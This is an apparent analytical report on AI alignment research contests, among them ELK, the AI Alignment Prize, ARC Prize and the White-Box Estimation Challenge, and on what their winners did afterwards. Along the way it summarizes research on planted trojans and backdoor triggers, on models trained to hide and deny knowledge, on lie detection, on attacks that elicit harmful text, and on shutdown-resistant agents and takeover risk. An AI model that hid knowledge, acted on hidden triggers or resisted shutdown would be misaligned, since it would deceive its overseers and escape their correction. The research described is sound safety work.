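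A discussion under those results shows how this attention helped one entrant. The entrant had suggested training many reporters, the part of the system that is supposed to answer honestly, and testing them all on unfamiliar inputs. The entrant expected honest reporters to be rarer than ones that say what a person would believe, and so proposed looking for the outliers. A reply, apparently from ARC, pointed out that there are exponentially many ways to alter a dishonest reporter so that it behaves oddly on unfamiliar inputs, and that each of them is likelier than the honest reporter. Nearly all the outliers would therefore be dishonest too. The entrant concluded that the approach was an interesting dead end.

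Someone who knew the problem well had settled, in a few lines, a question that could have taken the entrant weeks. Anyone with a similar idea a year later could still email it, but ARC had said it didn't plan to spend time on proposals sent after February 15, 2022.

### Why the AI Alignment Prize closed

After round one, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano wrote in *From Announcement* that the prize was a success and that 40 entries was much more than they had dared to hope for. A year later, round four drew ten. In the comments under the closing *Announcement*, Slepnev wrote that he had suggested cancelling the prize and the others had agreed. His main reason was that a project without growth is not fun to work on, even for an important cause, and he had no good ideas for making this one grow.

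One reader suggested accepting nominations, so that authors wouldn't have to submit their own work, and another suggested running the prize every two years. A third argued that the organizers could carry on, and cancel if a round produced nothing worth paying for, without losing much.

When this reader asked whether there was a better use for the money, one of the organizers seems to have replied that the prize was still a good way to spend it and that the main burden was the time it took. The reader asked whose time and got no answer. LessWrong's short history of the prize mentions the organizers' time. But reading ten entries in half a year can't have been a heavy load, and it was much lighter than in round one. The organizers probably minded the hours more because they had stopped enjoying the project.

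They also never seem to have published the lessons they learned. One organizer, evidently Mowshowitz, asked readers to remind him if he hadn't written them up within a month. When a reader did, he replied that he had put a reminder in his calendar. Someone later looked through Mowshowitz's posts since January, found nothing relevant and asked whether the post had ever come out. Nobody replied, and no such post has turned up since.

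The reader who sent the early reminder was confused that all three people behind the prize had engaged so little with questions and suggestions. The reader argued that if alignment is important, finding better ways to fund it should be a top priority. Anyone planning a new contest now has to piece the lessons together from a comment thread.

The organizers moved on only after the number of entries had fallen. They were still judging, paying and announcing new rounds while it dropped from 40 to 10, so their departure can't have caused that decline. It could explain only what happened afterwards, but the question was so broad that others could continue without them. Christiano, who had funded the prize, stayed with the subject, and three years later the organization he had founded opened the ELK contest.

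### ARC's route from ELK to random networks

ARC is the better test because it asked a specific question and wanted the answer for its own research. In January 2022 it described ELK as the focus of its research. By the end of the year it was still trying to solve ELK, but with a different method.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the example of the diamond in the vault. ARC would ask why the predictor expects the cameras to show the diamond, instead of training a reporter to say whether the diamond is safe. When nobody has tampered with anything, the predictor expects this because the cameras pick up light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. In a new case, ARC would test whether this explanation still accounts for the predicted picture.

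Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture looks the same, but the usual explanation, that the diamond's atoms are stable, no longer applies. Even an atom-for-atom replica would fail this test. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances don't shift them, but here someone engineered an enormous disturbance to end in the same arrangement. ARC suggests that if an action leaves the diamond on camera for the normal reason, we might as well define it as not stealing the diamond.

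This approach is called mechanistic anomaly detection. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, explained that it is attractive because it might catch bad behavior without anyone having to know exactly what that behavior looks like. But it needs a precise account of what an explanation is, and ARC didn't have one. Requiring explanations to be mathematical proofs would be too strict, since nobody expects to prove from a complicated network's weights that objects tend to stay where they are.

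ARC turned to heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity without proving it and which new information can overturn. The simplest kind presumes that events are independent until someone points out a connection. *Competing with sampling*, a later account of ARC's work, gives an example of why this could be useful. Suppose an alarm goes off only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of an alarm is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that probability by running the system on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ of them, while estimating the three conditions separately would take about three million.

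ARC published its paper on formalizing such arguments in 2022. By then, about a third of its research went to formalizing them and another third to using them to solve ELK. The remaining step was to find explanations for real networks, and ARC thought there was a good chance that no plan, including its own, would make this possible.

By 2024, ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* described the aim as combining mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network computes its outputs, with formal verification, which tries to prove that a system won't misbehave. In an overview of its research, ARC said it was no longer pursuing most of the approaches in the ELK report. The same overview covers a study of rare outputs from small language models, in which a method inspired by heuristic arguments beat random sampling but didn't beat methods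 that search for inputs that produce the rare output.

In 2025 ARC set a more concrete goal of doing at least as well as random sampling. Running a network on N random inputs and averaging the results gives an expected squared error of Var/N, where Var is the variance of the network's output. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network has an explanation of its structure, not much longer than the network itself, that would let an algorithm reach this accuracy in the same time. Because an explanation could simply include the average, ARC requires the algorithm to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

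The algorithm also has to reason from the network's structure instead of extrapolating from examples. Suppose the structure gives reason to expect an average of 0, but the algorithm tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an average of 1. ARC's algorithm should answer 100/2ⁿ, because there is no reason yet to assume that the other inputs behave the same way.

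ARC reported its first results of this kind on networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) is about multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, which are simple layered networks. ARC's main technique is cumulant propagation, which it introduced in an appendix to the 2022 paper. The technique starts from the known statistics of the inputs and estimates each layer's means, variances and more complicated correlations from those of the layer before. It is still unknown whether a similar method can match sampling in very deep or narrow networks, and trained networks are a key challenge.

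A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no latent knowledge to elicit. ARC is betting that it can extend its methods to trained networks by following each step of training, and one of its researchers has said that trained models are the real goal. *Competing with sampling* mentions ELK only in a footnote. The main text describes a hypothetical detector, analogous to the cameras in the vault, that flags catastrophic outputs, and the footnote deals with a model clever enough to fool it. ARC plans to make the detector so robust that a model could fool it only on purpose, and then to use anomaly detection to find inputs where an unusual reason keeps the detector from flagging the output.

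### Whether the contest prompted the change

When ARC announced its 2026 contest, it said its earlier prizes had been "more pedagogical or less central to our agenda". ELK was central to its agenda in January 2022, so ARC presumably meant that the ELK contest was pedagogical and the 2023 matrix contest was less central.

The original rules gave much the same account, so the organizer is probably not just playing down an old project. According to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a major purpose of the prize was to support people until they understood the problem well enough to start contributing. At least one entrant, who had recently moved to Berkeley to learn about AI safety, benefited in this way. They wrote that most of the value for them came from seeing ARC's method of proposals and counterexamples in action.

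The proposals may also have given ARC a good reason to change direction. ARC already suspected that better training data alone would not solve ELK, and that a solution would have to depend on a model's internal structure. Most of the proposals then repeated ideas it had already considered. ARC could sensibly have concluded that inventing more training methods was no longer productive, and that it needed a way to describe what a model's internal calculations are doing. If so, the contest worked, and one result was that the proposals stopped.

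ARC spent much of 2022 on heuristic arguments, so the timing is consistent with the proposals having caused the change. But ARC doesn't seem to have said that they did, and its own list of failed approaches might have been enough to cause it. ARC also said it expected to stay with similar theoretical problems until it became more pessimistic about solving them or grew enough to branch out. The work on random networks is still theory meant to help with alignment, so it arguably counts as a similar problem.

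In the discussion of *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, one outside critic of the new direction liked ARC's ideas but wanted a less ambitious, more collaborative version that did not aim at a universal theory. ARC replied that this was probably the best critique of its agenda since it began working on heuristic explanations.

ARC kept publishing questions for other people to work on. Its 2022 post on anomaly detection included several, such as how to recognize an input that sets off a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in a model. Another was a miniature version of ELK on a grid, where a diamond sits on a pressure plate in view of two cameras and a robber wakes up after 200 steps. The task is to distinguish cases where the diamond stayed in place from cases where other objects of the right color and weight replaced it.

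ARC still wanted answers, but of a different kind. Its 2022 contest had attracted people who could write a clever proposal in a few weeks of evenings. The new questions had no prize attached and required training networks and running experiments, while the theoretical work ARC kept for itself required a good deal of mathematics. Few of the 2022 entrants could have done either without learning new skills.

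### Other groups working on ELK

Work on ELK continued after 2022, so it did not depend entirely on ARC's attention. The EleutherAI experiments on models that make errors whenever "Bob" appears are one example. The literature review in *Split Personality Training* (2026) starts from ARC's 2021 report and traces work by several groups up to 2026. Some of them trained a separate decoder to interpret a model's activations, which is close to what ARC wanted its reporter to do. *Split Personality Training* instead trains a second persona inside the model, so that it has direct access to the model's internal states.

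In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model tailored its replies to a female user but denied knowing her gender when asked directly. The researchers then compared ways of helping an auditor guess the secret. The most effective was to write the opening words of the model's reply and let it continue, which requires no access to the model's internals. They released the models and code as a benchmark. Samuel Marks of Anthropic, a senior author, is presumably the Sam Marks who won the largest ELK prize. If so, he has stayed close to the question, now as an employee of an AI company.

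Two preprints from 2026 address ELK by name. One of them, *MechELK*, presents a method that locates the parts of a model that carry a piece of knowledge, checks that those parts cause the model's behavior, and then extracts the knowledge without changing the model's weights. It reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3 percent of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. This figure is self-reported and covers today's language models, not the worst case that ARC cared about.

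*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains the problem in ARC's terms, with a direct translator and a human simulator. Its method trains a model on evaluators of varying quality, tells it which kind it faces, and then asks it to behave as it would for an ideal one. Some ELK entrants had suggested a very similar method in 2022, training on increasingly careful human judges, labelled by level, and hoping that the model would extrapolate to the truth.

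The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave that idea no prize category of its own and objected that a model could do well at every level it had seen simply by learning how the training data was produced. The model might then behave badly when told to imagine a judge so good that no such process could have produced the data. In principle this objection also applies to an ideal evaluator in 2026, but a method that fails in ARC's imagined worst case can still improve the models people use.

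Other groups have adopted ARC's vocabulary and its basic problem, but mostly not its standard of success. They test methods on existing models and report how often those methods work, whereas ARC rejected any method for which it could describe a single possible failure. On a strict reading of the prize question, one could say that hardly anyone outside ARC continued with it. On a looser reading, ELK no longer depends on its organizer, and the groups that took it up didn't need a judge because they could measure their own results.

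This adoption weakens the case that organizers' attention is essential, though contest entrants may still have depended on it. None of the people behind this later work is known to have entered the contest, except Marks, if he is the same person. Researchers with their own models and methods could work on the question without ARC's help, but an entrant with a half-finished proposal still needed someone to check it.

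### When the field changes direction

Sometimes the field loses interest in a question while the organizer is still interested. In July 2026, Delaney warned that a prize for a particular approach to interpretability could be much less relevant a year later. His example was the decline of sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many features, few of them active at once, in the hope that people can make sense of each one. Someone who had offered a prize for the best sparse autoencoder when they were most popular might now be paying for work that fewer people want.

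Tools come and go quickly, though they don't always disappear completely. *MechELK* still uses sparse autoencoders for its first step. A paper by Burns, Ye and colleagues set off the burst of ELK posts in December 2022, but *MechELK* criticizes that paper's method for struggling with multi-step reasoning. The ELK problem has outlasted several methods, probably because ARC let entrants choose their own techniques for solving it.

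Delaney also worries that prizes can draw people away from more important research, and a prize that kept them on an outdated method for another two years would do that.

Organizers can't easily avoid this risk, because the questions that are easiest to judge tend to be the most closely tied to one approach. ELK was broad enough for other groups to adapt, but ARC had to judge the entries by hand and admitted that its judging was inconsistent. ARC's 2026 contest on random networks has a numerical score and allows any method, but the answers matter mainly if they can be extended to trained networks, as ARC hopes. One ARC researcher wrote that if no adequate algorithms exist for random networks, they would like to learn this sooner and give up on the project.

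## No place for the work to continue

Entrants without a laboratory or colleagues depend on the contest for a deadline, a judge and a reason for other people to read their work. They may stop when it ends because their work was not recognized anywhere else.

The two readers who had hoped to enter later rounds of the AI Alignment Prize fit this description, since both were still interested when the organizers closed it. The ELK winner who defended a proposal after the payout was in a similar position, because the discussion with ARC was in a comment thread that few people would have found later.

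### Mentors and recognition

In the 2019 discussion of the AI Alignment Prize, one commenter, apparently an organizer, had come to prefer paying beginners to study and be mentored. A lasting venue would have to provide both the funding and the mentoring, and money alone could not secure mentors because very few people understood the problems well enough to teach them. ARC had two researchers, and spending one hour a month on each of the 197 ELK proposals would have been more than a full-time job.

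Prestige was also scarce, as Slepnev had admitted, and prize winners receive their recognition all at once. Spending the next six months finding a flaw in a winning proposal is useful research, and in an established field someone could publish it or present it at a conference. The three main alignment contests did not reward such follow-up work.

A public score can partly make up for both shortages. Entrants can use it to check whether a new version is better than the last one, which would otherwise take an expert's time. It also gives everyone a rank, including people who win nothing.

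### The ARC Prize

The best record of a contest with a permanent venue comes from outside alignment. The ARC Prize Foundation, which has no connection to ARC, runs contests on a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. François Chollet published the puzzles in 2019, and other contests used them in 2020, 2022 and 2023. ARC Prize (2024) committed to an annual contest until somebody beats the benchmark.

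| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time open | about 5 months | about 7 months |
| Teams | 1,430 | 1,455 |
| Entries | 17,789 | 15,154 |
| Papers | 47 | 90 |
| Prize money awarded | $137,500 | $137,500 |

The prize money in the last row is the sum of the awards that ARC Prize listed each year. No one won the main prize in either year.

Between the two years, the number of teams rose 2 percent and the number of entries fell 15 percent. The 2025 contest was open for longer, so the level team count may hide a small decline. But the puzzles were also harder, which could easily have put people off.

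The growth in papers is more striking because ARC Prize paid $87,500 for papers in each year, so the average per paper submitted fell from about $1,860 to $970. In the AI Alignment Prize, the money per entry rose from round to round while entries fell. A better chance of winning money can't explain the extra ARC Prize papers. Some of their authors may have been responding to the benchmark's growing reputation, since ARC Prize (2025) reports that four leading AI companies had begun to include ARC-AGI scores in the documents that accompany their models.

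Some entrants came back. The ARChitects won the 2024 contest and came second in 2025, and Guillermo Barbadillo finished second and then fifth. MindsAI had the highest score in 2024 but was ineligible for a prize because it declined to publish its code. In 2025 it published its code and took third place. The 2025 winner, NVARC, was a new name, but *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes NVARC's system as building on the ARChitects' winning entry from the year before. The rule on publishing code made this follow-on work much easier.

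These are again the successful entrants, who are easiest to trace. ARC Prize doesn't say how many of the 1,455 teams had entered before, so most of the 2024 teams may have left and others may have replaced them.

The 2026 edition is still running, with separate tracks for papers, for the existing puzzles, and for ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3, after winning a 30-day preview contest in the summer of 2025. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*, Jack Cole, who had taken part in the contests that preceded the ARC Prize, advised on the preview entry. The second milestone closed on September 30. Team counts for 2026 should come with the final results, as they did in the two previous years.

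### The trojan detection challenges

A trojan is a backdoor that leaves a model behaving normally until a hidden trigger appears. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2022, entrants received a collection of neural networks and had to identify which ones contained trojans. The organizers had planted the trojans, so they knew the answers and could score entries automatically.

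The contest ran again in 2023, this time with large language models. Entrants received a model and a list of outputs that its trojans would produce, and had to find the triggers. In a separate track, entrants tried to make ordinary models produce harmful text.

The track on harmful text seems to have had the more lasting influence. In early 2024 a group that overlapped with the organizers published HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests with an automatic judge, which lets researchers compare attacks on language models. HarmBench has no deadline and pays nobody, yet it has been widely adopted, which is good evidence that people will keep working toward a shared score after the prize money has gone. But its users are mostly professional researchers, and provoking a harmful answer is a different problem from finding a hidden trigger.

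### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC's 2026 contest is the first alignment contest in this report to combine a public score, several rounds, a busy forum and a planned workshop. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* gives entrants the weights of a randomly generated network and asks them to predict the average output of each neuron in the last layer over random inputs. ARC chose the question after its research moved from ELK to estimating what networks do. AIcrowd, which specializes in such contests, runs the grading.

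Entrants submit a program, which has to produce its estimates within a fixed number of arithmetic operations. Faster computers therefore give no advantage. For each test network, AIcrowd calculates

score = E × max(f, C/B),

where E is the mean squared error, C is the computation used, B is the budget and f is a minimum multiplier. It then averages the scores across networks, and the lowest average wins. An entry with an error of 2 × 10⁻⁷ that uses 60 percent of its budget scores 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. The minimum multiplier stops people from winning with an extremely cheap but poor estimate. AIcrowd's page sets it at 0.5, but at least one Phase 1 entry averaged 0.48, so it was evidently lower in that phase. If a program exceeds its budget, AIcrowd replaces its answer with zeros.

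| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Budget (operations) | 68 billion | 272 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| Main prizes | none listed | $50,000 | $100,000 |

The method to beat is plain random sampling. One run of the Phase 1 network takes about 4.2 million operations (2 × 256² × 32), so the budget allows about 65,000 runs. Dividing one entrant's estimate of the output's variance, 0.0405, by that number gives an expected error of about 6.2 × 10⁻⁷, close to the 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ that entrants observed. Anyone could therefore tell immediately whether a new idea was better than random sampling.

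In Phase 2, $80,000 goes to the three best scores and $20,000 to the best algorithmic contribution. Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) say the $20,000 will go to the method that most improves ARC's understanding, and that a written explanation greatly increases an entry's chances. Entrants may use language models freely but must say where, and should label unchecked explanations as guesswork. Those who post their explanations publicly can also win community prizes, typically worth $500 to $5,000. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) offers the same prizes for useful feedback, such as reports of problems with the grading software.

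There are no final results yet. AIcrowd extended the Phase 2 deadline by four weeks, to October 17, 2026, and one entrant says the winners will be announced on November 15. When AIcrowd opened Phase 2, it was still re-running the Phase 1 entries on new networks to decide the prizes.

### What entrants shared on the forum

Entrants built on one another's work in the contest's forum before anyone had been paid. One of them, a security engineer, sorted the published methods by type and by measured results, and revised the list as others sent corrections. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) covered all 53 topics on the forum as of August 13, and an update five days later added 14 more.

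Much of the sharing concerned a geometric shortcut. Doubling the input to one of these networks doubles its output, so a program can account for an input's length exactly and only has to average over the directions it can point in. Two teams independently arrived at the same set of 66,048 evenly spread directions. Another entrant then proved, for an idealized version of the network, that no fixed set of that size with positive weights could do more than about 0.02 percent better, so others had little reason to look for one.

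An entrant called pranay212 combined a similar set of directions with another team's method of sorting neurons into those almost always on, those almost always off, and those that are uncertain, so that a program can reserve computation for the uncertain ones. The combination had an error of 1.55 × 10⁻⁷, 29 percent below the previous best published figure. According to jamesrahenry, it was the first published entry assembled largely from other teams' parts.

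Entrants also did some of the work that ARC had done for ELK. Someone showed that a trick the census had credited with a 5 percent improvement added only about 1 percent when combined with another trick, and jamesrahenry accepted the correction. The entrant keenanpepper generated 500,000 example networks with their layer averages, and another 10,000 with more detailed statistics. At least three entrants used this data.

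Even so, only 20 of the 311 entrants had published their findings, according to an article about the contest by jamesrahenry. One of the 20 found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions had scored better than theirs, and almost none of those came with an explanation. The score prizes give entrants a reason to keep a good method secret until the contest ends. But the rules require winners to release their code, so the best entries should eventually become public.

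The 14 write-ups that arrived between August 14 and 18 came at the deadline for the Phase 1 explanation prize, and jamesrahenry thought the money had no doubt encouraged some of them. They could be another temporary spike. At least one team that published its Phase 1 work went on to Phase 2, but it could still win money there. Activity on the forum in 2027 will be a better test, because all the prizes will presumably have been paid by then. AIcrowd plans a workshop at NeurIPS in December and a report comparing the submitted methods, which might give people a reason to stay.

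Recognition reached people who were unlikely to win. The security engineer mentions in his author's note that he finished 133rd on the public leaderboard and briefly held first place at the start of Phase 1, whereas a losing ELK entrant had no such result to show.

### Whether a venue creates interest

Venues may appear where people are already interested. ARC-AGI had been through several contests before the foundation promised an annual one, so its organizers knew that people would come. A similar thing happened with research close to ELK. In 2026, Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric ran Aletheia's Quest, in which 19 teams built detectors for lies told by AI models. EleutherAI spent four weeks on the contest and later described the hundreds of experiments it ran. But its researchers had published their work on models with planted errors long before it began, so the contest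 can't have created their interest.

The AI Alignment Prize had a forum and regular new rounds, but entries still fell, so those two things are evidently not enough. This counts against the simplest form of the view that interest fades because the work has no place to continue. Anyone defending that view has to argue that a score or a mentor was missing, and the prize's question was too broad to have had a score.

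The ARC Prize can't settle this either, because the foundation provided money and attention as well as a venue. It paid out the same amount in 2024 and 2025, but it also offered a much larger prize that nobody won. For 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* lists $700,000 in prizes for the older puzzles alone, and ARC Prize's *Paper Prize* adds $450,000. These two tracks already offer more than the whole contest did in 2024. If participation grows this year, the money will be as good an explanation as the venue.

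Stopping the prizes and leaving everything else running would separate the effect of the money from that of the venue. If teams kept submitting to the leaderboard, the venue would be the main reason. ARC Prize came close to this in 2024 with a second leaderboard that allowed far more computing power and offered no prizes. Seven systems appeared in its published results, three from outside researchers and four standard models from AI companies. That is a modest number, though the list may show only the best entries. The outside researchers could also hope for attention from the main contest.

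A venue is also hard to maintain without an organizer. AIcrowd has repeatedly revised the software that counts operations, regraded old entries after changes and answered questions about the rules. Without that work, entrants could still run the published test networks at home, but nobody would check their claims. When an organizer moves on, the contest usually loses its venue at the same time, so the two explanations often predict the same thing.

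### When the score no longer fits the question

People can keep competing on a leaderboard after the work has stopped being useful. The private test for the original ARC-AGI puzzles had 100 tasks and did not change between 2019 and 2024. By the end, entrants had tested programs against it roughly 10,000 times, which let them learn something about the test. ARC Prize acknowledged that teams in the 2020 contest had together solved 49 percent of the tasks by brute-force search. A program could therefore score well without the kind of reasoning the benchmark was meant to measure.

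The foundation replaced the puzzles in 2025, but new problems appeared within the year. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used the correct ARC-AGI color for each number even though the instructions didn't mention colors. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC-AGI data. It concluded that benchmarks have to keep changing, and released the games of ARC-AGI-3 in 2026.

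The White-Box Estimation Challenge ran into a similar difficulty within two months. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped entrants would find ways to reason from a network's weights, and its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* predicted that the best algorithms would avoid sampling entirely. In Phase 1, however, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. One entrant replaced parts of the standard formula method with exact values to find its best possible performance. Even with exact means and covariances at every layer, it would have finished about fifth.

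AIcrowd removed two entries at the top of the public board because no published method could explain their scores. Another entrant found a flaw in the counting software that roughly doubled the available budget, used it, then reported it and declared their own top-ten score invalid. Some people seem to have spent hundreds of submissions tuning their programs to the 50 public test networks. In the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed out a submission that used varying amounts of computation on the public networks but the same amount on every hidden one. AIcrowd answered that only fresh networks would decide the prizes.

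This works against cheating and tuning to particular networks, but it does nothing about honest sampling. ARC and AIcrowd addressed that by making the networks wider and shallower so that methods like ARC's own would be more competitive, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The change fits a measurement that jamesrahenry posted on the forum in August. He found that sampling and formulas were about equally good at the Phase 1 size, and that for networks 1,024 neurons wide, formulas stayed ahead to a depth of at least 48 layers, compared with the 16 layers used in Phase 2.

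The change helped keep the score close to ARC's question but made some of the Phase 1 work obsolete. At the same time, AIcrowd banned all computation outside its counting software, so entrants who had relied on other numerical libraries had to rewrite their programs. Entrants with little spare time might reasonably have stopped at that point.

The score still doesn't measure part of what ARC wants to learn. AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026) reports that ARC will review roughly the top ten submissions, possibly more, for the explanation prize, and will look for analysis of a network's structure that improved the result. Someone ranked fiftieth with a promising idea will probably have to rely on other entrants to notice it.

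## Where the explanations predict different things

Every explanation predicts a drop after the payout, so the drop alone can't show which one is right. Their predictions differ on who stops, when they stop and what would bring them back. In the table, a funded winner is one whose salary or grants already cover this kind of research.

| Explanation | Do funded winners continue? | Do unfunded winners continue? | When does the drop begin? | Does a new round or a new owner restore interest? |
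|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contest was a temporary spike | About as often as before the contest | About as often as before the contest | At the deadline, then it levels off | A new round brings another short spike |
| The money stops | Yes | Mostly no | At the payout, or when the prize money runs out | Yes, if it pays enough |
| The question is too hard | No, unless they find a new method | No | When ideas run out, perhaps before the deadline | No, but a new method might |
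| Entrants work in their spare time | Yes, if research is their job | No | At the deadline | Briefly, each time |
| The organizer moves on | Only if they can work without a judge | No | When the organizer stops answering | Yes |
| The work has nowhere to continue | Yes, if an employer provides colleagues | Mostly no | When the forum or leaderboard closes | Yes, if the venue stays open |

The money and spare-time explanations make almost the same predictions in the funding columns. Both predict that salaried researchers will carry on and amateurs will leave. To tell them apart, somebody would have to offer amateurs paid research time and see how many accepted.

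It is hard to tell whether work fell at the deadline or at the payout because the contests paid so quickly. The AI Alignment Prize announced its winners 15 to 20 days after each deadline, and ARC posted the ELK results after 22 days. Few people finish a piece of research in three weeks, so even a monthly count could not separate the two. The AI Alignment Awards took 73 days, which might be long enough, but nobody seems to have counted work on its two questions month by month.

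The contests also provide little evidence about the effect of new rounds. The AI Alignment Prize's rounds ran without a break, so interest had no time to lapse between them. A better test would be to reopen a question after a quiet year or two. None of the three contests has done this, since ARC's 2026 contest is on a different question from its 2022 one.

### Five winners after the payout

Some winners have left enough public traces for an outsider to follow.

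| Winner | Prize money | Paid work around the time of the prize | Later paid work | Later subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Turner | $10,000, AI Alignment Prize, 2018–19 | Doctoral student, teaching assistant | Grants, then Google DeepMind | The same question until 2022, then other alignment work |
| Sam Marks | $20,000, ELK, 2022 | Doctoral student in mathematics | Northeastern University, then Anthropic | Practical versions of ELK |
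| Jacob Hilton | $10,000 and a share of $5,000, ELK, 2022 | Apparently at OpenAI | ARC | ARC's newer questions |
| Thane Ruthenis | At least $5,000, ELK, 2022; $11,000, AI Alignment Awards, 2023 | Not known | Independent, seeking donations | How AI systems represent the world |
| Elliott Thornley | $16,000, AI Alignment Awards, 2023 | Apparently fellowships in philosophy | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | The shutdown problem, then wider alignment work |

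Thornley stayed closest to his prize question. An old, undated profile lists him as a fellow at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute who had earlier held a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety. In it, he said his work had mostly been about the moral importance of future generations and would mostly be about AI from then on. Since the profile is undated, the fellowship may have paid for some of the work he entered, in which case the prize was a second payment.

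Thornley was also moving in this direction before he won. His forum page, *Elliott Thornley*, lists a February 2023 post, "There are no coherence theorems", from ten weeks before the contest's deadline. The post disputes the claim that an agent has to maximize expected utility to avoid acting against its own interests. His winning entry proposed an agent that lacks some of the preferences expected-utility theory requires. He posted a paper on the shutdown problem three months after the payout, another on his solution in February 2024, experiments in July 2024, and a long paper in September 2025. That is 26 months of work on the prize question. His forum posts from 2026 are about other ideas in AI safety.

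Thornley is still developing the agent from his winning entry, which has no preference about when it is switched off and compares only outcomes of the same length. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he proves that an agent that meets this condition and some others maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to be switched off at each point. He compares this to the behavior of a person who is certain they cannot change their chances of dying.

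Such an agent has to violate one of the two conditions that Maximilian Snyder, another winner of the AI Alignment Awards, proved incompatible. If it assumes the same chance of shutdown, q, for all four actions in Snyder's example, action A is worth 10q and B is worth 11 − 10q, so it prefers A to B only if q is above 0.55. C is worth 10 − 10q and D is worth 1 + 10q, so it prefers C to D only if q is below 0.45. The agent can't have both preferences, so it violates the condition that an agent should take the higher expected payoff when two actions carry the same real chance of shutdown. It satisfies the other condition, because B is always worth 1 more than C and D is always worth 1 more than A.

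Elliott Thornley is now a postdoctoral associate at MIT, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Elliott Thornley*. He and his co-authors have trained simple agents to meet his condition and are scaling up the experiments. He is also considering whether training agents to avoid risk would keep them from trying to take over, since a takeover attempt could fail. This idea draws on the economist Matthew Rabin's theorem that, in effect, even slight caution about small stakes implies extreme caution about large ones. The hope is that an agent could take the risks ordinary work requires but still avoid the risk of attempting a takeover.

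Other people have continued his work. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out six assumptions behind his theorems. One is that the agent cares about tampering with its shutdown button only insofar as it changes the chances of each outcome. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns records of AI agents at work into tests of how they respond to shutdown, cites three of his papers. So there is some interest in the question beyond the winner and the organizers, though two papers don't show how much.

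Turner also stayed with his question for years. Round three of the AI Alignment Prize paid him for whitelisting and for a follow-up post on "clinginess", which a commenter had called whitelisting's most damning flaw. A clingy system avoids causing unapproved changes but also tries to stop other people from causing them. Turner then introduced a replacement for the whole scheme in *Towards a New Impact Measure*.

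The replacement became the basis of Turner's round-four entry. It measures an action's impact by how much the action changes the system's own ability to pursue a range of randomly generated goals. Earlier measures looked at how much the world itself had changed, so a bomb in an empty desert might count for as much as one in a city, even though it does hardly any harm to what anyone wants. Turner showed that a penalty based on his measure worked first in tiny simulated worlds and then, in 2020, in larger and more chaotic ones.

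He worked on limiting AI systems' impact until June 2022, 41 months after his second payout. In that time he finished a doctorate and received at least three grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, one of them for his thesis research. He switched to experimental work at the end of 2022 because the field was moving quickly, he was tired of arguing on LessWrong, and a colleague had persuaded him that arguing online wasn't very productive. By November 2023 he was a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

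No row in the table of predictions describes his case very well. He had funding, a result he was proud of and other researchers to talk to. In 2024, he thought AI had developed differently than he had expected, and that worries about a robot breaking vases because it took a cleaning order too literally now seemed quaint. He still thought his method might one day help AI agents recognize when to check with people before doing something drastic.

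The ELK winners stayed in the field but changed the question they worked on. According to his own page, *Samuel Marks*, Marks received his doctorate from Harvard in May 2023 for work in p-adic Hodge theory, a branch of number theory. He had won his prize more than a year earlier, assuming he is the Sam Marks on ARC's list. According to MATS's *Sam Marks*, he spent the summer after the contest in the first full-scale cohort of MATS, a program that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors. ARC provided some of the mentors. He then became a postdoctoral researcher at Northeastern University and now leads a team at Anthropic.

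Marks's team still works on recognizably the same subject he won a prize for. MATS's *Samuel Marks* describes the team's goal as overseeing AI systems by what is going on inside them, including detecting lies that nobody could spot from the answers alone. His forum page, *Sam Marks*, lists an April 2024 post on a simplified version of the problem, in which two classifiers give the same answers on all the available examples, one of them for the wrong reasons, and researchers have to tell them apart by their internal calculations.

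Marks and his co-authors trained a classifier on a small language model to identify people's professions from text in which profession and gender always went together. The classifier mostly learned to detect gender. On balanced test data, it got gender right 87 percent of the time and profession only 62 percent. They found the 67 internal features that most influenced its answers, judged that 55 of them concerned gender, and switched those off. Accuracy on profession rose to 89 percent. Retraining the final step raised it to 93 percent, matching a classifier trained on balanced data from the start.

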